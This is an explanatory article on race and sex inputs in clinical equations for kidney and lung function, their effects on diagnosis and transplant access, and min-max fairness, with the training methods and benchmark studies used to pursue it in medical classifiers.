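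A second blood marker, cystatin C, helps because its level depends much less on race. The new race-free equation that combines both markers was more accurate than the one using creatinine alone and had a smaller gap between groups. Even with the creatinine equations, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, which is accurate enough for many clinical decisions.

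The change still moved many people across diagnostic boundaries. Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan (2022), in *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, applied the 2009 and 2021 equations to a national health survey. They estimate that 1.0 million American adults, all of them Black, moved to a more severe stage, and 4.5 million, none of them Black, moved to a milder one. The share of Black adults with an estimate below 60 rose from 7.1% to 9.9%, while the share of other adults fell from 7.5% to 5.9%.

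### Transplant waiting times

In the United States, patients can start collecting waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to about 20. The 2009 coefficient raised a Black patient's estimate from 20 to about 23, so Black patients had to get sicker before they could start. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a median potential delay of half a year.

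The national transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new registrations from 2022, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. This change did not help patients already on the list, so since January 5, 2023, hospitals have had to backdate the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.

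Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated this policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using data on 181,314 candidates (HealthDay, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) summarizes the results. More than 21,000 Black candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years, and 7,484 of them had a transplant during the study. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then leveled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Other events could have contributed to the rise, but its timing makes the policy a likely cause.

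Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any waiting-time credit, partly, it seems, because records were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 eligible patients, 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results.

The most accurate equation may not do the most for equal access. According to UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022), Ku and colleagues found that the equation with both markers still left racial differences in the waiting time patients could accumulate before dialysis. The race-free creatinine equation may reduce those differences the most, although Ku wanted this confirmed in other groups of patients.

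### Lung function

Spirometry measures how much air a patient can breathe out, and how fast. The laboratory compares the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex, and until recently also race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* describes older equations that lowered the expected value by 12% for Black patients and 6% for Asian patients. The 2012 equations used separate data for each group, but their expected values for African Americans were still 10–15% lower.

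Suppose the expected value for a white man is 4.0 liters and a patient breathes out 3.0. If he is white, that is 75% of the expected value. If he is Black, a 12% reduction lowers the expected value to 3.52 liters, and the same breath is 85% of it. A doctor who considers anything below 80% abnormal would investigate only if the patient is white.

The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* compared them with the 2012 equations. Among Black patients, switching to the race-neutral equations increased the classified severity of disease for 621 (22.8%) and decreased it for seven. Among white patients, it decreased the classified severity for 1,100 (19.3%) and increased it for ten.

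More severe results can help Black patients get treatment and disability benefits. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists these among the benefits that race adjustment may have denied them. But more severe results could also lead a surgeon to decide that a patient's lungs are too weak for an operation. The effects are reversed for White patients. Some will avoid an unnecessary diagnosis, and others may lose treatment or benefits they need.

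Determining which lung equation is correct is harder because there is no equivalent of a measured GFR to compare the expected value with. The expected value is only an average among people considered healthy, so if many of them grew up with polluted air, a low average may reflect damage that doctors ought to notice. Researchers can instead check how well each equation predicts patients' later outcomes. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that low lung function has similar implications for mortality across racial groups, and that race adjustment does not improve the prediction of clinical events or complications after surgery. This evidence makes the case for removing race stronger for lung equations than for kidney equations.

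### What the four families imply

The four families of definitions do not agree about race, and some of them give different answers for the two organs.

| Family | Kidney estimate from creatinine | Lung function |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Keep race, since the gap in error is smaller | Remove it, since the same lung function carries a similar risk in each group |
| Individual | Remove it if similar patients have the same blood result; keep it if they have the same measured GFR | Remove it if similar patients have the same lung function |
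| Counterfactual | Keep it if race affects creatinine but not the kidneys | Keep it under the full definition; remove it if a result may reflect damage from pollution |
| Min-max | Almost a tie: the larger group error is 3.7 with race and 3.9 without | No verdict without an agreed true value |

For kidney disease, even demographic parity favors the old equation, because 7.1% and 7.5% are much closer than 9.9% and 5.9%. But Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, so nearly equal rates of early disease are suspicious. Yap and colleagues suggest that the race adjustment could help explain the mismatch. Faster progression of the disease among Black Americans could also explain it.

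Counterfactual fairness conflicts most directly with unawareness. If being Black raises creatinine for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, a race-free estimate of kidney function would differ if the same patient were of another race, even with identical kidneys. A race coefficient of the right size cancels this effect. But this argument depends on knowing the cause, and *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes the difference more to culture than to biology. If the cause were diet, for example, the coefficient would be wrong for every Black patient who ate differently.

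The full counterfactual definition has the same defect for lungs as in the pollution example, because adjusting for race also removes the effect of real lung damage.

Min-max fairness gives a general reason to allow race as an input. With enough data, adding an input can't worsen the best result a developer can achieve for the worst-served group, because the developer could still choose a model that doesn't use it.

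### Removal and calibration

Critics of race adjustment have good reasons to distrust race as a medical variable. Race is a social category, and sorting patients into "Black" and "non-Black" ignores the diversity within each group. AAFP's *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools* mentions a multiracial patient who did not understand why a tool needed a race at all. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study of one hospital's lung tests, technicians sometimes recorded their own guess at a patient's race instead of asking.

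The opposing argument is that a crude variable may still carry information about risk, and that removing it can harm the group with more disease. In the made-up population, suppose the record shows whether a patient is in the high-risk or the low-risk band, but a developer removes the group label. The 1,700 low-risk patients from both groups then all score 7.4%, which is too low for group A, whose true risk is 10%, and too high for group B, whose true risk is 5%. If a doctor orders a cheap follow-up test for everyone above 8%, the 800 low-risk patients in group A, 80 of whom are ill, no longer get one.

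Leaving race out of a heart disease risk score could cause some Black patients to miss preventive treatment. If their risk really is higher for reasons missing from the record, a race-free score will underestimate it. Critics of including race point to an older set of equations that, according to AAFP, gave a 40-year-old Black man who did not smoke a higher risk than a white smoker of the same age, a result they consider absurd.

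The 2021 kidney equation errs in the other direction. It slightly underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so they are diagnosed earlier and can join the transplant list sooner. Inker and colleagues warn that it can also cause overdiagnosis and lead doctors to withhold drugs that are unsafe at a low GFR. Other patients risk a missed diagnosis or being prescribed a drug their kidneys cannot handle. So poorer calibration may still benefit a group overall, depending on what doctors do with the result.

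The best solution is to replace race with a direct measurement of whatever it stood in for, as cystatin C partly does. The Digital Medicine Society similarly recommends "race-conscious" tools that use the most relevant clinical and social factors, instead of a blanket removal of race. Where no such measurement exists, a developer should at least check calibration in each group before and after removing race, because an equation that treats everyone alike can still give results that are consistently too high or too low for one group.

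### Sex as an input

Most of the reforms keep sex as an input, including the 2021 kidney equation and the race-neutral lung equations. Muscle produces creatinine, and men have more muscle on average, so the same creatinine level indicates worse kidney function in a woman. At a level of 1.4 mg/dL, a 60-year-old woman has an estimated GFR of 43, compared with 58 for a man of the same age. Using the man's formula for her would put her disease in a milder stage.

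Cut-offs for blood tests can also depend on sex. Walther and colleagues define anemia as a hemoglobin level below 12 g/dL in women and 13 g/dL in men. A single cut-off of 13 would class many women with normal levels as anemic, while a single cut-off of 12 would miss anemia in some men.

Sex is still only an approximation of muscle mass, so kidney estimates that use it may be misleading for a muscular woman or a frail man. Measuring muscle directly would serve them better. The objection to race-specific lung equations can also apply to sex-specific ranges. If women's hemoglobin were lower partly because many of them lack iron, a lower cut-off for women would treat a correctable deficiency as normal.

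The case for using sex is also weaker when the classifier is trained to predict doctors' past diagnoses. If doctors overlooked heart attacks in women, a classifier that learns from their records and has sex as an input will miss them too. The biological argument justifies using sex only where sex improves the prediction of an outcome that doctors have measured equally well in women and men.

### The position in late 2026

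KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools. Besides kidney and lung medicine, these include cardiology, where the race-free PREVENT equations became standard in March 2026, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). In 2025, the magazine For The Record described a study that had found 48 clinical calculators with race as an input. Developers had removed race from only seven, including calculators for anemia in pregnancy, vaginal birth after a cesarean and urinary infections.

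American health systems have adopted the 2021 kidney equation unevenly, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026). *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European laboratory federation still supports the 2009 equation without the values for Black patients and recommends more use of cystatin C. For Black patients, this amounts to deleting the race coefficient, the option with the largest error in the test by Inker and colleagues.

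American law does not forbid race as an input. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule from the US health department (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (§ 92.210). The term covers equations and calculators as well as software, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. Health organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. These duties took effect on May 1, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations*, 2024).

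They still appear to be in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability, along with the sex discrimination protections that the ruling left intact. Its notice does not mention § 92.210.

Enforcement is less certain. In July 2026 HHS ended liability for "disparate impact", or unintended discriminatory effects, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. It will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. It is unclear whether HHS would still act against a tool that unintentionally disadvantages Black patients, because Section 1557 takes its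 ban on race discrimination from Title VI. The same rule removed a provision that let organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they had served poorly, which could affect remedies like the backdated waiting times.

An X-ray classifier that recognizes race without having it as an input could largely escape these rules. The duty to search for risky tools applies to tools whose inputs measure race, and a hospital that bought the classifier for its accuracy would not have intended to discriminate.

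## Min-max fairness as the best result for the worst-served group

Group, individual and counterfactual fairness all require predictions or error rates to match in some way. Min-max fairness has no such requirement. It allows any difference between groups, as long as no other available model would give the worst-served group a lower error. Write *e*(*h*, *g*) for the error of model *h* in group *g*. In the definition of Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, the fair model is the *h* that minimizes

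max over all groups *g* of *e*(*h*, *g*).

Min-max fairness means finding each model's highest group error and choosing the model for which it is lowest. The error can be any measure where lower is better, such as the share of ill patients the model misses. Researchers who use a measure where higher is better, such as AUC, instead maximize the lowest group value and call this max-min fairness.

Developers can rarely know the lowest error that any model could reach. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) and *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) therefore use a relative definition, in which the fairer of two models is the one with the better result for its worst-served group. This comparison ranks the available models but doesn't show that any of them is good enough.

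### A choice between three models

Suppose a hospital can choose between three models for a disease that affects 200 patients in group A and 100 in group B. All three have the same specificity in both groups, so they differ only in the ill patients they miss.

| | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Missed in A | Missed in B | Total missed | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 75% | 20 | 25 | 45 | 25% |
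| Model 2 | 74% | 74% | 52 | 26 | 78 | 26% |
| Model 3 | 86% | 78% | 28 | 22 | 50 | 22% |

A hospital that wants the fewest missed cases picks model 1. Equality of sensitivity picks model 2, and min-max fairness picks model 3.

Model 2 is hard to defend because it has the lowest sensitivity in both groups. Choosing between models 1 and 3 is more difficult, because model 3 finds three more ill patients in group B than model 1 but eight fewer in group A. A supporter of min-max fairness has to explain why the three additional diagnoses in group B matter more than the eight lost in group A.

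### The Pareto refinement

Min-max fairness depends only on the result for the worst-served group, so it can permit harm to other groups even when nobody benefits. A model with 80% sensitivity in group A and 78% in group B would tie with model 3, although it misses 12 more ill patients in group A.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, rule out such models using Pareto optimality, a concept from economics. One model dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no available model dominates it. Martinez and colleagues choose the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest worst-group error. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) instead describes a rule that breaks ties in worst-group error by comparing the second-worst group, then the third, and Diana and colleagues choose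 the tied model with the lowest overall error.

A model with equal errors across groups can never have a lower error than the min-max model in any group. Its shared error is also its highest error, which cannot be below the min-max model's highest error. Every other group in the min-max model does at least as well as the worst one. In the example, model 2 misses 26% of ill patients in each group, while model 3 misses 14% in group A and 22% in the other group. A hospital that insists on equality would therefore do better to start from model 3 and worsen its results in group A until both groups have a sensitivity of 78%. This would miss 66 ill patients, compared with 78 for model 2. Martinez and colleagues leave the decision to worsen a group's results to policymakers. Diana and colleagues think this procedure shows what is wrong with equality as a goal.

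Researchers using the COMPAS data on criminal defendants found that training for equal errors across race and sex gave every group a higher error than training for min-max fairness. Group errors ranged from about 29.5% to about 32.5% with min-max training, and from 38% to 39% with equal-error training.

A model can also satisfy both equality and min-max fairness. If a model has equal errors across groups and no other model would lower the error of every group, it is min-max fair, because any model with a lower maximum would lower every group's error. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses this relation to train min-max models. With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap is always the min-max one, but with three it may not be. For example, miss rates of 10%, 25% and 30% have a larger gap than rates of 17%, 18% and 32%, but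 a lower maximum.

### Rawls and error rates

Researchers often justify min-max fairness by citing the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged, a rule he called the difference principle. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes how computer scientists have taken up his ideas. *Algorithm Design* (2021) calls a developer "Rawlsian" if they judge a model by the larger of two group errors.

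Behind a veil of ignorance, a very cautious person who might belong to either group would choose model 3. But someone who knew only that they would be one of the 300 ill patients would have a 15% chance of being missed by model 1 and a 16.7% chance of being missed by model 3, so they would need a special reason to focus on the worst case.

Rawls thought there was a reason to give priority to the worst off when people choose the basic institutions that shape their whole lives. That reason applies less clearly to one diagnostic tool among many. The group with the highest error rate may not be disadvantaged. When Martinez and colleagues predicted people's incomes, a model with standard training was right for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men. Min-max training raised the figure for men to 81.0% and lowered it for women to 91.9%, though few readers of Rawls would consider men the least advantaged.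 Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that Martinez and colleagues give no moral reason for caring about accuracy. In diagnosis, accuracy obviously matters because a missed disease can injure or kill, but that reason does not depend on Rawls.

*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) notes that Rawls ranked other principles above the difference principle. One of them is fair equality of opportunity. Hertweck and colleagues read Rawls as first discarding every arrangement that violates fair opportunity and only then applying the difference principle. If unequal sensitivity counts as an unequal opportunity to be healthy, his theory could give equal sensitivity priority over min-max fairness.

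Another dispute is whether the worst-off are groups or individuals. Suppose 20 of the 28 ill patients whom model 3 misses in group A have an unusual form of the disease that it never detects. They are the worst-served patients in the hospital, but min-max fairness gives them no priority because group A has the higher average. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs* describes the approach as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. Rawls himself compared the average prospects of social classes, which gives the group version some support, but most later philosophers apply such principles to individuals. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of each group instead of its average.

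### The leveling-down objection

The stronger argument for min-max fairness comes from what can happen when developers pursue equality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply an old objection from moral philosophy. For a classifier that detects cancer, it has these steps:

1. Equality concerns only the gap between groups, not the level. A sensitivity of 20% in both groups satisfies it as well as 90% in both.
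2. Developers usually choose the most accurate model among those that are equal enough, and the cheapest way to close a gap often includes lowering sensitivity in the better-served group.
3. Lower sensitivity harms patients in that group, because more of their cancers go undetected.
4. This loss does not help the other group. Detection is not a scarce good that one group has to give up before another can have it.
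5. If a change harms some people and directly benefits nobody, it is justified only if equality is valuable enough in itself or has sufficient indirect benefits.
6. Neither is usually true in diagnosis, so developers should not level down.

The original classifier from the made-up population shows why the second step is plausible. Its sensitivity is 60% in group A and 55% in group B. A developer can equalize these rates by no longer flagging about 17 of group A's high-risk patients, or by flagging 100 more low-risk patients in group B.

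| Change | Sensitivity in both groups | Ill patients found | False alarms | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 17 high-risk patients in A unflagged | 55% | 10 fewer | 7 fewer | 3 more |
| Flag 100 more low-risk patients in B | 60% | 5 more | 95 more | 90 more |

A developer who wants equal sensitivity with as few wrong decisions as possible will take the first option. The classifier then misses ten more ill patients in group A, and group B's results do not change.

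Leveling up produces 19 false alarms for every additional ill patient found, which makes sense only if doctors would flag anyone with a 5% risk. If they would, they should first flag the 800 patients in group A with a 10% risk, since that produces only nine false alarms for each ill patient found. Leveling up therefore favors group B over patients who are more likely to be ill.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses of this kind. In their example, a lung cancer program has lower sensitivity for Black patients than for white patients. They would flag more of the Black patients about whom the program is least certain, until the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable. They object only to then removing flags from white patients to close the rest of the gap. They also complain that studies often report only the gap, which hides leveling down. For example, a reader told only that model 2 had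 a gap of zero would not know that it missed 78 people.

Their alternative is to set a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum sensitivity were 75%, models 1 and 3 would pass and model 2 would fail. Someone has to choose that minimum, which min-max fairness doesn't require. But min-max fairness also allows a model whose worst-served group has a sensitivity of 30%, if every other available model has a lower sensitivity for its own worst-served group.

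### Replies from egalitarians

Strict egalitarians dispute the sixth step because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when it makes nobody's life worse. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as the best account of justice even when it requires leveling down, but only before justice is weighed against other values. An egalitarian can therefore say that model 2 is better than model 3 in one respect and still refuse to use model 2 because its 28 additional missed cases matter more. The leveling-down objection does not refute this view, but the view gives a hospital no reason to choose model 2.

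Another reply is that inequality can do harm indirectly. If a program works visibly better for one group, members of the other may feel like second-class patients and stop trusting the hospital. Mittelstadt and colleagues answer that leveling down can itself be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure showed Black residents that the city would rather have no pools than integrated ones.

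Leveling down is easier to justify when the good is scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention funding for college sports, where men's teams have received far more than women's. If a college cannot afford to raise every team to the men's level, equality requires taking some funding from the men's teams. The fourth step of the objection then fails, because the women's teams can gain what the men's teams lose. Hospital beds may also be transferable in this way, but a correct X-ray reading cannot be taken from one group and given to another.

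Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that leveling down can be a legitimate protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licenses until the courts settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A hospital could similarly refuse to use a classifier for any patient until the manufacturer improved it for group B. This might work if the manufacturer could fix the problem quickly, but group A's patients would lose the benefit of the classifier in the meantime. The argument also supports only withdrawing a classifier temporarily, not training one to miss more disease permanently.

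### How training reweights the groups

To train a min-max model, developers make errors in badly served groups count for more. The method of Diana and colleagues works as follows.

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the patients.
2. Train a model that minimizes the weighted sum of the group errors.
3. Measure each group's error and multiply its weight by exp(*η* × error), where *η* is a step size. The weight of a group with a high error grows faster.
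4. Train a new model with the new weights, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
5. Keep all the models and pick one at random for each new patient.

In the made-up population, standard training without the group label gives every low-risk patient the same score of 7.4%, which is too low for group A. The error, measured as the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, is 0.121 in group A and 0.068 in group B, so group A gains weight. With a step size of 1, group A's weight is 1.7 times group B's after ten rounds, and the shared score has risen to 8.0%. After fifty rounds, the weight is about 13 times group B's, and the score is 9.6% and still approaching 10%, the correct score for group A.

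Diana and colleagues prove that with *K* groups, the worst group's error comes within *ε* of the best possible value after ln *K* / (2*ε*²) rounds. For two groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds, each of which trains a new model. The proof also requires each round to find the best possible model for its group weights, which is possible with linear regression but not guaranteed with neural networks.

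A relaxed version of the method sets a limit on every group's error and minimizes the total error within that limit. A group gains extra weight while its error is above the limit and loses it when the error falls below. In the three-model example, a hospital that accepted a miss rate of up to 25% would choose model 1, while one that accepted only 24% would choose model 3.

Training thousands of large neural networks is impractical. Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) present in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, updates the weights and the model together in a single run:

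1. Take a training case and calculate the model's loss on it, which is a measure of how wrong the prediction is.
2. Multiply the weight of that case's group by exp(step size × loss).
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on this case, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

This takes less than 5% longer than standard training. Training requires knowing each patient's group, but using the finished model does not.

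GroupDRO can fail when a large neural network memorizes its training data, because the loss falls to almost zero in every group and reweighting the groups then has almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognize blond hair in celebrity photographs. With ordinary settings, both standard training and GroupDRO were almost perfect on the training photographs, but on new ones their accuracy was only 41.1% in the worst of four groups defined by sex and hair color. They then added a strong penalty on large parameters to stop the networks from memorizing. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with GroupDRO and fell to 37.8% with standard training. With this penalty, average accuracy was slightly lower for GroupDRO (93.5%) than for standard training (95.8%).

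Networks memorize small groups most easily, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* cases, where *C* is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds *C*/10 for a group of 100 cases but only *C*/100 for a group of 10,000, so training puts more weight on the small group. But Zhang and colleagues found that GroupDRO was no better on medical images than simply balancing the groups.

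### Weaknesses of the definition

The worst-served group may be harder to diagnose. In the example with the missing group label, group A's error cannot fall below 0.120, because its patients' outcomes are less predictable. Group B's error never rises above 0.070, even when its patients get the scores that are right for group A. Reweighting therefore continues until the model ignores group B altogether. Group A's error falls by less than 0.001, and 900 people in group B receive scores twice their true risk. Whether this matters depends on what doctors do with the score. If they order a cheap test for everyone above 8%, the change restores that test to 80 ill patients in group A and also gives it to 855 healthy people in group B.

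Zhang and colleagues suggest that chest X-rays of older patients may be harder to classify because these patients often have several illnesses. They also found that wrong labels could be a cause. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that a program had labeled as showing no disease and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over, a group in which the classifiers also did poorly. If a group's high error comes from wrong labels, giving that group more weight trains the classifier to reproduce the mistakes. Martinez and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels are trustworthy.

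The result also depends on the measure of error. In the original made-up population, group A is worse served if one counts all wrong decisions (16% against 9%), but group B is worse served if one counts only missed cases (45% against 40%). Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage that min-max fairness is not subject to an impossibility theorem like the one for calibration and equalized odds. That is true once someone has chosen a measure, but different measures can require different models, so choosing a measure can involve a similar conflict.

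Diana and colleagues point out that if only missed cases count as errors, the min-max solution is to flag everyone. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation* avoids this by minimizing the highest miss rate or false positive rate in any group. In the made-up population, this would mean flagging about 29% of group B's low-risk patients, which would find 13 more ill people and raise 244 more false alarms. The rule treats a 32% miss rate and a 32% false positive rate as equally bad, which few doctors would accept both when a flag leads to a cheap blood test and when it leads to an operation.

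Min-max fairness also requires someone to choose the groups. When Martinez and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, they grouped patients by age, ethnicity and whether they had died, because standard training gave poor predictions for patients who died. The lowest accuracy in any of the eight groups was 19.0% with standard training and 72.6% with min-max training, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. Grouping by age and ethnicity alone could have hidden the low accuracy for patients who died. But finer groups are smaller, so their measured error rates are less certain. If a group has only 25 ill patients and a true sensitivity of 80%, the measured sensitivity will typically be off by about 8 percentage points. Among many such groups, the one with the worst measured result may be last only by chance.

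Min-max fairness also places no limit on what the other groups may lose. A model with 79% sensitivity in both groups would rank above model 3, even though it would find 14 fewer ill patients in group A and only one more in group B. The relaxed version proposed by Diana and colleagues lets a hospital avoid such a trade, but the hospital must then decide how much error it will tolerate in the worst-served group.

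Finally, min-max fairness may leave a large gap between groups. If one counts all wrong decisions, the original classifier in the made-up population is already min-max fair, since no use of its scores could produce fewer errors in either group. Yet the error rate is 16% in group A and 9% in group B. Equalizing these rates with the same information would require 70 more wrong decisions in group B. To lower group A's error rate, the hospital would need a better test, as cystatin C was for kidney function.

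## What happens when classifiers are trained to be fair

Several teams have tested whether training for group or min-max fairness makes medical classifiers fairer. They trained hundreds or thousands of classifiers on the same medical data, some with fairness methods and some with standard training. Most of the fairness methods brought no reliable improvement, and those that closed a gap between groups usually made something else worse.

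### Balancing and penalties on chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on two public collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease. They compared patients by race or ethnicity, sex and age. The simplest method they tried, balancing, samples patients from small groups more often so that every group has equal weight in training. GroupDRO and Just Train Twice are meant to help the worst-served patients. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the patients the first got wrong. Other methods aim at equalized odds, mostly by adding a penalty when the scores of ill patients, or those of healthy patients, differ between groups.

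No method beat balancing on any measure. Balancing sometimes beat standard training, mainly in AUC. Just Train Twice seemed to produce less accurate and less well-calibrated networks.

The penalties produced equalized odds only when they were heavy. As Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from zero, where the method is the same as balancing, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between ethnic groups eventually disappeared. But AUC fell and calibration error grew in every group, and whenever a group's sensitivity rose, its specificity fell. This goes beyond leveling down, because the worse-served groups lost accuracy too.

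Group and min-max fairness also conflict when a developer has to choose one model from many. Zhang and colleagues chose settings by the AUC of the worst group, which led them to use light penalties, and the gaps between groups remained.

### Choosing among trained models

The MEDFAIR benchmark covers a much wider range of images. Zong and colleagues compared eleven algorithms, including standard training, on ten collections of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, CT scans and brain MRI. The smallest collection had 110 scans and the largest had 370,955 images. They trained over 7,000 models and ranked the algorithms on each collection by overall AUC, the AUC of the worst group and the AUC gap between groups.

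No algorithm ranked significantly above standard training on any of the three measures. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and does not use information about patient groups, had the best average rank for worst-group and overall AUC, but its lead was not statistically significant. Zong and colleagues note that methods of this kind can widen the gap between groups even when they improve results for everyone.

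The way they chose among trained models did make a significant difference. Developers normally train many versions of a model with different settings, such as the size of each training step, and keep one. Suppose 80% of patients belong to group A and there are four versions:

| Version | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 80% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 88.8% |
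| 3 | 86% | 85% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 85% | 83% | 84.6% |

The usual rule selects version 1, which has the best overall result. Minimax Pareto selection first discards version 4, because version 3 is better for both groups, and then selects version 3, which has the best result for its worse-performing group. A compromise rule, distance to optimal, selects version 2, which is closest to a hypothetical model with the best result seen in each group (92% and 85%).

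Zong and colleagues applied these three rules to models with standard training. Minimax Pareto selection ranked significantly better than the usual rule on worst-group AUC (an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3, versus about 2.5), and its overall AUC was not significantly lower. A developer can therefore move toward min-max fairness without a special training method, though ranks do not measure the size of the improvement.

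### Worst-case training on hospital records

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on hospital records. They tested standard training on everyone against separate models for each group, balancing, worst-group selection and five versions of distributionally robust optimization, the family that includes GroupDRO. The models predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days for 212,140 Stanford patients, and deaths among 21,139 and 30,680 patients in two intensive-care databases.

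With few exceptions, no alternative beat standard training for any group. In one exception, balancing reduced the calibration error for Black patients in the Stanford model of hospital deaths from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.3.

Worst-group selection was less useful here than in MEDFAIR. Choosing the Stanford mortality model by its worst-group AUC raised overall AUC by about 0.007 but did not raise the worst group's AUC, and it increased calibration error. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that benefits they did not see in their large datasets may appear in smaller ones. Several of the MEDFAIR collections have only a few hundred scans, so dataset size could explain the different results.

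Experiments by Pfohl and colleagues also show that the measure of error can misdirect min-max training. In the Stanford data, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. The average loss was higher in groups with more deaths, almost regardless of how well the model ranked the patients. A method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss will concentrate on the oldest patients because more of them die. When they applied such methods to age groups, predictions became worse, particularly for younger patients. The version that corrected for each group's death rate did the least damage.

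### Fairness at another hospital

A classifier that is fair where it was developed may not be fair elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam (*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, 2023; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024). They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often a network missed disease.

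On the Boston images, standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. For an enlarged heart, the gap between patients over 80 and those under 40 was about 20 points. GroupDRO and an adversarial method called DANN each closed this gap with little loss of AUC. In DANN, a second network predicts the patient's group from the classifier's internal features, and training penalizes the classifier when the prediction is correct.

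This seems compatible with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that equality made every group worse off, because Yang and colleagues looked only at missed disease, which is a less demanding test than equalized odds. A classifier can equalize one error rate by raising or lowering all the scores of one group. This works like a different threshold for that group and leaves the AUC within it unchanged, but it worsens calibration. In recognizing X-rays without disease, Yang and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger calibration gaps between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

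Accuracy carried over to the other hospitals reasonably predictably, but fairness did not. When networks detected fluid around the lungs and fairness was measured across age groups, the networks that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For detecting a collapsed lung, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 pairings of task and attribute and only weakly positive in another three.

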